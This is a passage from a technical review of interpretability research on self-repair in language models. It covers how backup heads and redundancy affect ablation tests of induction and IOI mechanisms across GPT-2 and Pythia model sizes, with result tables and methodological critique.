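Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so lower is better. In GPT-2 small, the loss fell by 12.40, from 12.61 on the first block to 0.21 on the second.

In each model, Wang mean-ablated the five heads whose attention showed the clearest induction pattern. In a second ablation, Wang removed a wider community of heads that included most of these five. Wang found the communities from the weights alone, by linking heads where one seems able to read the other's output and then using a standard algorithm to divide the network into groups.

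| Model | Heads in total | Gain lost without five induction heads | Heads in the community | Gain lost without the community | Gain lost without as many random heads from outside it (median of five sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% | 6.9% |
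| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% | 2.9% |

Removing five heads takes out 3.5% of all heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large. If the number of induction heads grows with the total, many more of them remain in a large model after five are removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, counted 25 heads with the induction attention pattern in Pythia-1.4B. This may be why the GPT-2 rows seem to show that larger models have far more spare induction heads.

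The shrinking share cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Pythia-2.8B, five heads are only 0.5% of the total, yet removing them destroyed 41.3% of the gain. Copying depends much more on a few heads in this model than in GPT-2 large, which is smaller. The difference between the two families is therefore larger than the change with size within Pythia.

The percentages also understate the damage to the larger GPT-2 models, because loss is logarithmic. Removing five heads from GPT-2 medium raised the loss on the second block from 0.20 to 0.62, which means the model's typical probability for the correct token fell from 82% to 54%. That is much less harm than in GPT-2 small, where it fell from 81% to below 0.1%, but more than a reader would expect from the 4.7% figure.

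The community ablations are convincing only if removing random heads does much less damage. In GPT-2 small and medium, removing equally many random heads typically reduced the gain by 2% to 3%, even when Wang took the same number from each layer. In GPT-2 large, random removals typically reduced it by 20% to 24%, and removing the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, so the ablation damaged much more than copying. Wang does not count a sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, as evidence because random removals typically reduced its gain by 64% to 97%.

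In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads. Removing 443 random heads from outside it typically eliminated only 2.9% of the gain, so copying depends on this group specifically. But the community includes more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no separate set could have the same number of heads in every layer. Removing one of the closest-matching sets, which shared 222 heads with the community, typically eliminated 90.5% of the gain.

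A community can also include the heads that induction heads depend on, as well as spare induction heads. In GPT-2 small, it includes head 4.11, a previous-token head. Removing 4.11 alone reduced the gain by 1.9%, and removing the 24 other non-induction heads in the community reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9%, although the five induction heads were still in place. Wang takes this as a sign of redundancy, and some of the 24 can probably do what 4.11 does. But much of the loss may have come from cutting off the induction heads' input, not from removing heads that could have replaced them.

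Wang did not measure what the surviving heads contributed before and after the ablation, so the experiment cannot distinguish backup heads from parallel redundancy. GPT-2 medium may just have many induction heads that all copy at once, which would fit Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

### How many heads respond to damage?

Gupta and colleagues give two counts for the IOI task. The first is the number of retrieval heads, which they identify by scoring each head on each prompt. A head gets half a point if its strongest attention from the last position falls on "Mary" and the model's top prediction is "Mary". It gets another half point if its strongest attention from the second "John" falls on the first. A head qualifies with an average score of 0.1, which it can reach by meeting just one of these conditions on a fifth of the prompts.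 The test is loose, and its second condition matches the behavior of duplicate-token heads.

The second count comes closer to the number of active backups. The researchers ablated enough retrieval heads to remove about 0.8 logits, then found the smallest set of other heads, excluding copy-suppression heads, that supplied 90% of the positive response. The table compares both counts with each model's total number of heads, calculated by multiplying the numbers of layers and heads per layer that Biderman and colleagues list.

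| Model | Heads in total | Retrieval heads | Share of total | Responding heads | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 98 | 26% | 9 | 2.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 27 | 21% | 1 | 0.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 105 | 27% | 14 | 3.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 283 | 28% | 19 | 1.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 266 | 26% | 32 | 3.1% |
| Pythia-12B | 1,440 | 389 | 27% | 34 | 2.4% |

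The numbers of retrieval heads and responding heads both roughly quadruple from the smallest model to the largest, but so does the total number of heads. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M, yet it has the fewest heads in total and the fewest of both kinds. Both counts therefore seem to follow a model's total number of heads rather than its number of parameters.

Heads differ in capacity between models, however. Each head in Pythia-1B works with vectors of 256 numbers, compared with 64 in Pythia-410M and 128 in Pythia-12B. The one responding head in Pythia-1B accounted for most of an attention response of about 1.1 logits, while Pythia-12B had 34 responding heads but a net response of only 0.07 logits.

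The count of responding heads also depends on how evenly they share the response. If one head supplies 90% of it, the count is one, even if 20 others contribute a little or would contribute a lot with that head also removed. The count measures how widely a model spreads its response to one particular ablation, and more heads may be able to respond.

### Matching the damage

To compare how much models repair themselves, researchers have to damage them equally. Removing the same number of heads from each model does not do this, because the ten leading retrieval heads contribute 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another.

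Gupta and colleagues therefore adjusted the ablation to each model. Using 1,000 prompts, they zeroed retrieval heads in order of direct effect until the removed contribution was close to a target, scaling down the last head where necessary. They then applied each model's ablation unchanged to 2,000 new prompts. Before ablation, the models also had similar logit differences, between about 4 and 5, and each gave the right name the higher logit on at least 99% of prompts.

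They divided the result into five terms:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the output harm, D is the deficit and R is suppression release. B is the change in the direct effects of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the contribution of the final normalization. For Pythia-12B, in logits, this gives

0.851 − 0.076 − 0.144 − 0.049 = 0.582

which matches the measured harm of 0.581 apart from rounding. The equation holds by definition, because every change in the output has to appear in one of the terms. What the experiment reveals is how large each term is.

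The share repaired is (D − H) / D. The last four columns of the table divide this share among its sources, with B split into heads and MLP layers.

| Model | Deficit (logits) | Output harm (logits) | Share repaired | Suppression release | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% | 73% | 21% | −1% | 15% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% | −6% | 139% | −11% | 6% |
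| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% | 19% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% | 9% | 8% | 9% | 6% |

A share above 100% means the model favored "Mary" slightly more after losing heads that supported "Mary". This happened in all three smaller models. Repair dropped sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and was the same at 6.9 and 12 billion. This looks more like a step than a steady decline, although six models are too few to establish the shape.

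The smaller model repaired a larger share of the damage regardless of how much damage the researchers chose. By interpolating between ablations, they estimated that at a deficit of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M repaired about 110% and Pythia-12B about 24%. When they removed ten heads from each model without matching the damage, the figures were about 80% and 29%.

The smaller models all repaired the full deficit, but in different ways. In Pythia-410M, most of the repair came from copy-suppression heads suppressing less. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, these heads did not reduce their suppression, and other attention heads made up the whole deficit. No single mechanism therefore weakens steadily as the models get larger. A smaller reduction in suppression explains much of the gap in repair between the smallest model and the largest, but not the drop after Pythia-1.4B. In that drop, the share of the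 deficit repaired by reduced suppression rose from 0% to 19%, while the share repaired by other heads fell from 100% to 10%.

### Holding the responding heads fixed

The net response to damage can be small even when individual heads change a lot, because some heads may contribute more while others contribute less. To measure how much the helpful changes matter, Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding the responding heads at their normal output at the last position. Later components could still react. In another run, they also held the copy-suppression heads fixed.

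| Model | Deficit | Harm with nothing held | Harm with responding heads held | Harm with copy-suppression heads held too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

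Preventing the response made the damage worse in every model, so the larger ones still have working backups. In Pythia-12B, it added 0.30 logits of damage, four times the net response of all the heads outside the ablated and copy-suppression groups. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over more heads may include more changes that cancel each other out, but they did not test this.

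Pythia-2.8B shows that a model can respond strongly and still repair a low share of the damage. With both the responding and copy-suppression heads held, its output harm was 1.770 logits, twice the deficit. The deficit counts only the ablated heads' direct contribution to the answer. The researchers set those heads to zero at every position in the prompt, so later components that relied on them probably failed too. Together, the responding and copy-suppression heads prevented about 1.3 logits of harm, more than in any other model, but they had more damage to offset. Part of the harm could also come from the experiment itself, since it combines outputs from an undamaged run with a damaged model.

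The response itself looks weaker in the two largest models. Holding both groups added 0.34 logits of harm in Pythia-6.9B and 0.44 in Pythia-12B, compared with 0.80 in Pythia-410M and 1.04 in Pythia-1B. The figure for Pythia-1.4B, 0.49, is harder to compare because holding the heads also reduced the deficit slightly.

In Pythia-1B, one kind of repair seems to replace another. The single backup head that responded restored about 1 logit, yet holding it fixed added only 0.10 logits of harm. Also holding the copy-suppression heads fixed added another 0.94. When the backup head cannot raise the score of "Mary", the prediction of "Mary" stays weaker, so the copy-suppression heads presumably subtract less from it. In the normal run, they did not reduce their suppression because the backup head had already restored the prediction. The contributions in the previous table therefore describe one experiment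 and do not show how much each group could repair if the others were unable to.

As described earlier, the backup heads in Pythia seem to respond to the retrieval heads indirectly, through changes passed on by other components. A weak backup response in a large model could therefore come from a change anywhere along that route.

### Other models and other damage

The evidence from Meta's OPT models is less complete. Gupta and colleagues compared four model sizes at a deficit of 0.5 logits and found less suppression release in the larger ones. In OPT-6.7B, the copy-suppression heads even subtracted slightly more after the damage. But this comparison covers only one source of repair. When the researchers removed increasing numbers of retrieval heads from OPT-125M and OPT-6.7B, both models showed substantial repair, although the damage differed between them.

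The researchers also tested two methods for making models cheaper to run. One of them, quantization, stores weights with less precision. They reduced the weights of the leading retrieval heads to 4 bits and left the rest of the model unchanged. In Pythia-410M, 55% of the deficit reached the output, compared with 91% in Pythia-12B. In OPT, the proportion rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. The Pythia models between those two sizes did not follow a smooth trend, and two of them never reached the target deficit of 0.5 logits, even with 40 and 170 heads quantized.

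The amount of repair also depends on the type of damage. Pythia-410M recovered all of its loss after ablation but only 45% after this quantization. In a separate test with deliberately crude quantization, ten of its heads lost 1.70 logits and the output fell by 0.54, so the model repaired 68% of the loss. These differences within one model are almost as large as those between model sizes.

The other method, pruning, removes parts of a model altogether. The researchers switched off half of the heads, searching up to 200,000 random selections for the three that included the most of the ten leading retrieval heads. With these three selections, repair fell as models got larger but stayed positive. With more typical selections, it varied around zero and had no consistent relationship with size. Pruning half of the heads also removes many that would have responded to the damage, so it tests both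 the damage and the capacity to repair it. Neither method altered the copy-suppression heads, so a deployed model that loses some of them could repair less.

Repair can also differ widely between models of nearly the same size. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues tested restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, compared with 32% for Pythia-6.9B in the matched comparison. Chinchilla's score was the logit of one answer relative to the average token, while Pythia's was the difference between the logits of two names. A backup head that copies both names, as two do in GPT-2 small, would restore the first score but not the second. Model size doesn't explain the gap, which could come from this difference in scoring or from differences in the training data, task or ablations.

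### Why might smaller models suppress more?

In the undamaged Pythia-410M, copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the model's logit difference. In Pythia-12B they subtract 0.2 logits, or 5%, so the larger model has less suppression to release.

Gupta and colleagues propose an explanation based on how the answer builds up across layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the four smaller models, the average logit difference rose above its final value and then fell. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, it was highest at the output. They hypothesize that smaller models overshoot and need later suppression, while larger models form the answer more precisely.

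To test this, they examined ten training checkpoints from each of four models. The overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together, which is consistent with the hypothesis but does not show that one caused the other. They left out the checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B because they could not establish which stage of training the files came from. Wang similarly found that two published files labeled as early checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B contained the finished model.

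The hypothesis has other difficulties. The overshoot appears when the score compares the two names, but not when it compares "Mary" with the average of all other tokens. Some of the apparent fall also comes from rescaling the vector separately at each layer, so suppression cannot account for all of it. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B also fit the hypothesis poorly, because both overshoot but the matched damage released no suppression in either. In Pythia-1B, this may be because the backup head acted first. Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains only one source of repair and not the sharp drop in the response of other heads.

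### Do copy-suppression heads help or hurt in Pythia?

Gupta and colleagues treat copy suppression in Pythia as working against the right answer. Tigges and colleagues found that it helps, because the copy suppression heads lower the score of the wrong answer, "John".

Much of the disagreement may come from how the two groups chose their heads. Tigges and colleagues included a head in their main analysis only if it passed a test for its type and ablating it lowered the logit difference. Ablating a head that suppresses "Mary" raises the logit difference, so such heads are excluded, and every copy-suppression head that remains must be helpful. An appendix to the paper lists negative name-mover heads as a separate class, but the description of the circuit does not include them.

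Gupta and colleagues compared finished models using a test based only on the weights. The test checks whether a head attends to a token that the model already predicts and then lowers that token's score. They took the two heads that scored highest on this test in each model, so the test did not determine in advance which name the heads would suppress. When they studied training, however, they kept only heads that worked against the right answer, the reverse of the filter that Tigges and colleagues applied.

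Both kinds of head probably exist in the same models. Dahiya and Blondin found heads that suppress the repeated name in Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues found heads that reduce the logit difference in favor of "Mary" by more than 1. A single head could also do either, depending on which name the model predicts more strongly before the head acts. Researchers could settle the question by using both tests to select heads in one model, then measuring the heads' effects on the "Mary" and "John" logits separately.

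The disagreement affects how much repair counts as suppression release, but not the total, because the deficit depends only on the ablated heads and the output harm is measured at the end of the model. If Gupta and colleagues had classified another head as copy-suppressing, its change would have counted as suppression release instead of as a response from other heads. They also took exactly two copy-suppressing heads at every model size, so if larger models spread suppression over more heads, some of their release would be counted as a response from other heads.

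### What else changes with size?

Each Pythia model in the comparison comes from a single training run. The error margins that Gupta and colleagues report cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The sharp drop between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B could therefore be an effect of size or a peculiarity of one or two runs. Biderman and colleagues also trained every size on a version of the data with near-duplicate texts removed. Repeating the experiment on those models would take little compute and would help show which explanation is right.

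The architecture changes along with the number of parameters. Between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, the number of layers rises from 24 to 32 and the total number of heads from 384 to 1,024, while each head becomes narrower. Any of these changes could affect how the model distributes computation.

The larger models also trained on fewer tokens relative to their size. All the models saw 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 730 per parameter for Pythia-410M and 25 for Pythia-12B, so the larger ones may have had less time to develop backups relative to their size. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B also learned the IOI task more slowly than the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Slow learning cannot explain the whole pattern, since Pythia-2.8B learned quickly and still repaired less than half of its loss. Comparing models trained for different lengths of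 time would help separate the effects of model size and training.

The prompts are narrow as well. Gupta and colleagues generated all of them from 30 sentence templates, and every model did the task almost perfectly. Repair may change differently with model size on tasks that small models do poorly, or in circuits with more steps.

The largest model in these measurements of self-repair has 12 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues suspected backup behavior in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model but did not measure how much other components compensated, so the trend beyond 12 billion parameters is unknown.

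## How can compensation mislead an ablation test of whether a mechanism persists?

An ablation test can miss a mechanism that a model still uses, because other components may restore most of what the ablation removes. The drop in score depends on how much the ablated heads contributed and on how much the rest of the model made up for them. Two models that use the same heads to the same extent can therefore show very different drops.

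### The faulty inference

Suppose a researcher knows that name-mover heads supply the answer to the IOI task in a small model, and wants to know whether a larger model works the same way. The argument might run:

1. In the small model, name-mover heads supply the answer.
2. A test of what heads copy picks out the name-mover heads in the larger model.
3. If the larger model used these heads for the task, ablating them would greatly lower its logit difference.
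4. Ablating them barely lowers it.
5. Therefore the larger model does not use them, and the mechanism has gone.

A model can use heads without needing them, so removing heads it uses won't necessarily make it do much worse. In GPT-2 small, for example, ablating the three name-mover heads lowered the logit difference only slightly. A researcher who relied on this test would conclude that GPT-2 small lacks the mechanism, even though it was discovered in that model.

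The assumption is not safe in general, because a model can restore some of the lost contribution. The share restored can also differ between models, so the drops may not even rank the models in the right order.

Three hypothetical models each have a logit difference of 4.0 before ablation. A researcher ablates the primary heads in each model and counts the mechanism as present if the logit difference falls by at least 10%, or 0.4 logits.

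| Model | Deficit (logits) | Repair (logits) | Output harm (logits) | Fall in logit difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 5% | Absent |
| B | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 40% | Present |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5% | Present |

The primary heads supply half of the logit difference in both A and B, but the test detects the mechanism only in B. It also ranks C above A, although the heads contribute four times as much in A. Lowering the threshold to 4% would let A pass, but A would rank below C whatever the threshold.

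A mechanism can seem to fade as models grow if the larger model compensates more for its ablation, or to emerge if the smaller model does. Real experiments could mislead in either direction. Removing five induction heads does far less harm in GPT-2 large than in GPT-2 small, but on the IOI task the smaller Pythia models repair more of the damage. Gupta and colleagues ablated heads that supplied between 16% and 21% of the logit difference in each of six Pythia models. The three larger models lost roughly 11% to 14% of their logit difference and the three smaller ones lost nothing, so a test that required a 10% loss would have detected the mechanism only in the larger models.

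### Redundant causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation that underlies ablation. In this theory, which the philosopher David Lewis formalized in 1973, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. An ablation tests for this dependence by removing a component and checking whether the behavior remains. The theory has well-known problems with events that have more than one sufficient cause.

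Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have shattered it alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, or without Billy's, so a test that removes one rock at a time implies that neither rock broke it.

Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. In this case, called preemption, Suzy's rock clearly broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it because Billy's rock was on its way.

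Overdetermination could occur in a neural network if two heads feed a neuron whose output levels off. Suppose either head alone raises the neuron's output from 0 to 0.9, and both together raise it to 1.0. Ablating one head then lowers the output by only 0.1, even if the other head does not change in response, while ablating both lowers it by 1.0.

Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption, and writes that ordinary ablation would find the primary head but not the backup. This is true only if the repair leaves enough of the primary head's effect to exceed the threshold. In model A, the test would miss both heads.

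The effects of ablation come in degrees, whereas the events in these puzzles either happen or don't. Even in model A, the logit difference falls by 5%. But according to Mueller, researchers usually apply a threshold and discard everything below it, which turns the graded measurement back into a yes or no. Accepting a few missed components for the sake of a practical method is also risky, because the omissions may not be random. Mueller suggests that models may encode some kinds of behavior more redundantly than others, and ablation would miss those more often. Comparisons of model size have the same weakness if redundancy varies with size.

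Mueller notes that no one had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Redundant components usually add to one another's effects, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. The documented cases are of preemption.

Redundancy also affects automated searches for circuits, which remove connections one after another. If two connections do the same thing, the search can delete whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that small differences between sets of prompts can change which connection is deleted, which would explain why they found different circuits for the same computation. So if a connection appears in the small model's circuit but not in the large model's, the search may have deleted it from the large model's circuit and kept an equivalent one.

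The last step in a causal chain also may not depend on the first, even when each step depends on the one before it. Mueller's example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward her, ducks and survives. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked, but she didn't survive because of the boulder. Similarly, a component can strongly affect the next step of a computation without much affecting the final answer.

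Mueller found steps of this kind in Pythia-70M. Earlier researchers had identified a feature, a pattern in the output of one attention layer, that helps the model continue numbered lists. They had searched for parts of the model that affect the final answer and found nothing that fed into this feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activity as the target and found a chain that detects individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. A researcher who measured only the final answer could wrongly conclude that a model lacked these steps.

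### Heads that matter only as a group

Components that seem dispensable when ablated one at a time can be essential as a group. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of whole numbers. Each model had four layers, each with four attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 20 components. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists had eight to eleven.

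Ye gave every component two scores. The ablation score was the fall in accuracy when the component's average output replaced its actual output. The gradient score, a common guide to which parts of a network to prune, measured how sensitive the model's error was to small changes in the component's weights. If both scores measure importance, they should rank the components similarly. On the reversal task they mostly did, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 across nine training runs. On sorting, the average was only 0.27 across ten runs, and individual runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

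Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if its gradient score ranks it at least six places higher than its ablation score does, and a "hidden hero" in the reverse case. On the sorting task, removing one bloat lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one model, single removals did no harm on average, but joint removal eliminated all 73 points of accuracy. In another, single removals lowered accuracy by an average of 9 points and joint removal lowered it by 14.

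Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss for a single component. The natural prediction is the sum of the individual losses. The sorting models had 3.5 bloats each on average, counting only attention heads. If Ye removed all of these together, the individual losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss was about four times that.

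Bloats looked useless when ablated one at a time, but they mattered as a group. When Ye removed the top two components of each kind from the sorting models, accuracy fell more on average for bloats (25.4 points) than for heroes (13.9 points), although the results varied widely between models. This suggests that the bloats' high gradient scores were justified, contrary to Ye's conclusion that gradient scores overvalue them.

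None of this proves that the surviving components compensated. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number in it was right, and this kind of score can hide damage until the damage is large enough to change an answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 4.0 logits, and three heads each supply 1.5 of that. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2.5, so the answer is still right. Removing all three leaves −0.5, so the answer is wrong. Accuracy is unaffected by the first removal and falls to zero after the second, although no surviving component changed its output. Ye did not measure what the surviving components contributed, so the experiment cannot distinguish this kind of parallel redundancy from self-repair. The models are also tiny compared with language models, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

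### When a head's effect depends on the rest of the model

Ablation can make the most important name-mover head in GPT-2 small look minor. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of measuring a head's effect on the IOI task, both using a normal prompt and a corrupted one with three unrelated names. Noising, a form of resample ablation, runs the model on the normal prompt but replaces one head's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and replaces one head's output with its output from the normal prompt.

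Let Y(p, h) be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt p and the head has its output from prompt h. Then

noising effect = Y(normal, normal) − Y(normal, corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, normal) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

If the head's contribution added to those of the other components, the two effects would be equal and the interaction would be zero. A negative interaction means the head makes less difference when the rest of the model is also running on the normal prompt. We would expect this if other components could do the same job.

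Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, name-mover head 9.9 had a denoising effect of 2.575, the largest of the model's 144 heads. Its interaction was −2.281, which left a noising effect of only 0.294, the twelfth largest. Ablation alone would show about a ninth of what this head can add by itself.

The four backup heads that most resemble name-mover heads also ranked lower by noising (between 15th and 128th) than by denoising (between 4th and 12th). Three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same noising effect with or without the name-mover heads, although backup heads might be expected to matter more once the name-mover heads are gone. Others did behave like backups, with the effect of 10.2 rising from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of 11.2 going from −0.36 to 0.24. A negative interaction therefore shows that a head's effect depends on something else in the model, but doesn't identify what that is.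 The effects here are total effects, so they can differ from the direct effects that researchers used to identify the backup heads.

Denoising is not a more accurate replacement for ablation, because it misses heads that depend on other heads. The IOI circuit has nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, which together detect the repeated name. All nine are among the top 26 heads when ranked by noising, but only one, induction head 5.5, is in the top 26 when ranked by denoising, in 19th place. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads has very little effect while the others have nothing to detect.

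Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that three things limit the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ change in the head's output × change in what bypasses the head × maximum curvature

Here, everything else that reaches the residual stream at that point bypasses the head, and curvature measures how far the later computation is from simple addition. Using two very similar prompts makes the changes smaller. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost alike, with a correlation of 0.919, compared with 0.509 for the prompts with three unrelated names. But swapping the names also hides part of the circuit, because none of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 under noising.

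With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Some of this drop may occur because the larger model has more heads, and if most of them have effects close to zero, their order is largely noise. Still, the interaction can clearly remove a different share of a head's effect in each model, so single-head ablation results are not on a common scale.

Researchers could easily miss this problem if they tested their methods only on artificial transformers with known circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 programs that other researchers had compiled into transformers for this purpose, and in 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component.

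### Damage unrelated to the mechanism

Ablation can also make a mechanism look more important than it is. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the harm from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from giving later components false or contradictory information through the replacement. For example, if a researcher replaces a head's output with one from a prompt about Alice, later heads may act as if Alice were in the sentence.

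To separate the harm of deleting information from the harm of spoofing, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with the constant that changed the model's predictions least. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete the same information, because their replacements also carry none about the current prompt. Any extra harm they do must therefore come from spoofing. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the best constant did a median of 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, across all attention heads and MLP layers. Many of those components have little to do with the task, so spoofing may account for a smaller share of the harm when researchers ablate the primary heads.

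In a fourth invented model, D, the heads that resemble name-movers add nothing to the answer, but setting them to zero disrupts later layers and lowers the logit difference by 15%. D would therefore pass the 10% test without using the mechanism, while A would fail despite using it. Both errors can also affect the same experiment. If spoofing lowered model A's logit difference by another 0.2, the total drop would reach 10% and A would pass by accident.

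Rushing and Nanda raise the concern that ablation can produce internal states that no input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports a similar problem with three common interventions, none of which is simple ablation. These interventions moved a network's internal activity further from its natural range than ordinary variation does, even when the network still behaved as intended.

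Heads that survive an ablation can add to the harm. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was gone. So some of the harm from ablating the circuit came from heads outside it, which pushed the model toward the wrong name when their input was damaged.

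Comparing an ablation with random ones of the same size does not always expose this kind of error. Wang removed two directions from the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-6.9B, and the model lost 89.5% of its ability to copy a repeated sequence. Removing two random directions reduced that ability by only 0.2%, so the chosen pair looks specific to copying. But removing the chosen pair also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6, so the model's typical probability for the correct token fell by a factor of more than 5,000, which shows that the two directions matter to nearly everything the model does.

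### What does it mean for a component to be important?

One could argue that the ablation test correctly measures how much a model's behavior depends on a mechanism, even if it doesn't show whether the mechanism persists. Model A loses only 5% of its logit difference without its primary heads, so its behavior doesn't depend on them much. On this view, the total effect is the true measure of importance, and compensation is part of how the model works.

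An ablation effect that includes compensation is the right measure when the question is what would happen if the heads were missing. An engineer who wants to prune heads from model A needs to know that the loss will be 5%, even though the heads normally supply half the logit difference. Mueller likewise accepts that, for editing or pruning a model, the components that affect the output may be all that matter.

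The total effect shows only what happens under the change that the researcher tested. If the engineer also prunes the backup heads, model A could lose up to half of its logit difference. In Ye's sorting models, an engineer who relied on single ablations could remove several components that each seemed harmless to remove and destroy the model's ability to sort. The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. Pruning a head resembles zero ablation more than resample ablation, and the two ablations can disturb the model in the same way but by different amounts.

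The defense fails when the question is how an undamaged model reaches its answer, which is what we are asking when we ask whether a mechanism persists in larger models. Models A and B both get half of their logit difference from the same type of head, regardless of what they would do without those heads.

The direct effect is closer to what we want here because it describes the undamaged model, but it is not a complete measure of importance. It misses heads that act through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. It can also overstate a head's contribution, because it measures what the head writes even when a later component, such as an MLP neuron, erases most of it. In that case, the total effect measures what the model gains from having the head.

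Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect that is fully repaired after ablation is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. They leave the question open, but are not too worried about how it affects finding circuits within a single model. That task only requires separating important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that partial repair won't change the result. They expect trouble when repair is complete, which may happen on narrow sets of prompts, and when a component is close to the threshold between important and unimportant.

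Both problems are more likely to affect comparisons of model size. On the narrow IOI task, three of the Pythia models repaired all of the damage, and the harm in the other three barely exceeded a 10% threshold.

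## Which tests can tell a persisting mechanism from its backups?

Persistence concerns the undamaged model, so the best evidence for it comes from measuring what the heads do before removing anything. Ablation instead helps identify what else in the model could do the same work. Researchers need several tests to find these backups, because each test can give false positives.

### What heads do in the undamaged model

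A function test checks whether a head behaves as the mechanism requires. A name-mover head, for example, should attend to the right name from the end of the prompt and copy whatever name it attends to. But backup heads can pass this test too. Gong and colleagues found that the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small give "Mary" 19% of their attention on average, compared with 3% for other heads. When heads are ranked by this attention alone, a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.96 (the AUC), where 0.5 is chance.

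Passing a function test therefore shows that a head can perform the function, but not that the model relies on it. Measuring the head's direct effect helps show whether it does. Gong and colleagues selected heads that attend to the right name and copy names, then sorted them by direct effect. The three largest contributors were the three known name-mover heads. Of the five weak contributors, three were documented backups and two (11.1 and 11.6) were not on the original list. Together, the two tests can thus distinguish the primary heads from likely backups without ablation.

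Measuring a component's direct effect on the answer works only for the last step of a circuit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a component at an earlier token has no direct effect on the answer. Heads that detect the repeated name have to be tested by their effect on the next step, for example by checking whether changing their output shifts the name-mover heads' attention.

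Reporting the direct and total effects together narrows down what a head or group of heads is doing, although each combination has more than one explanation:

| Direct effect | Total effect | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The heads supply the answer and little makes up for their loss |
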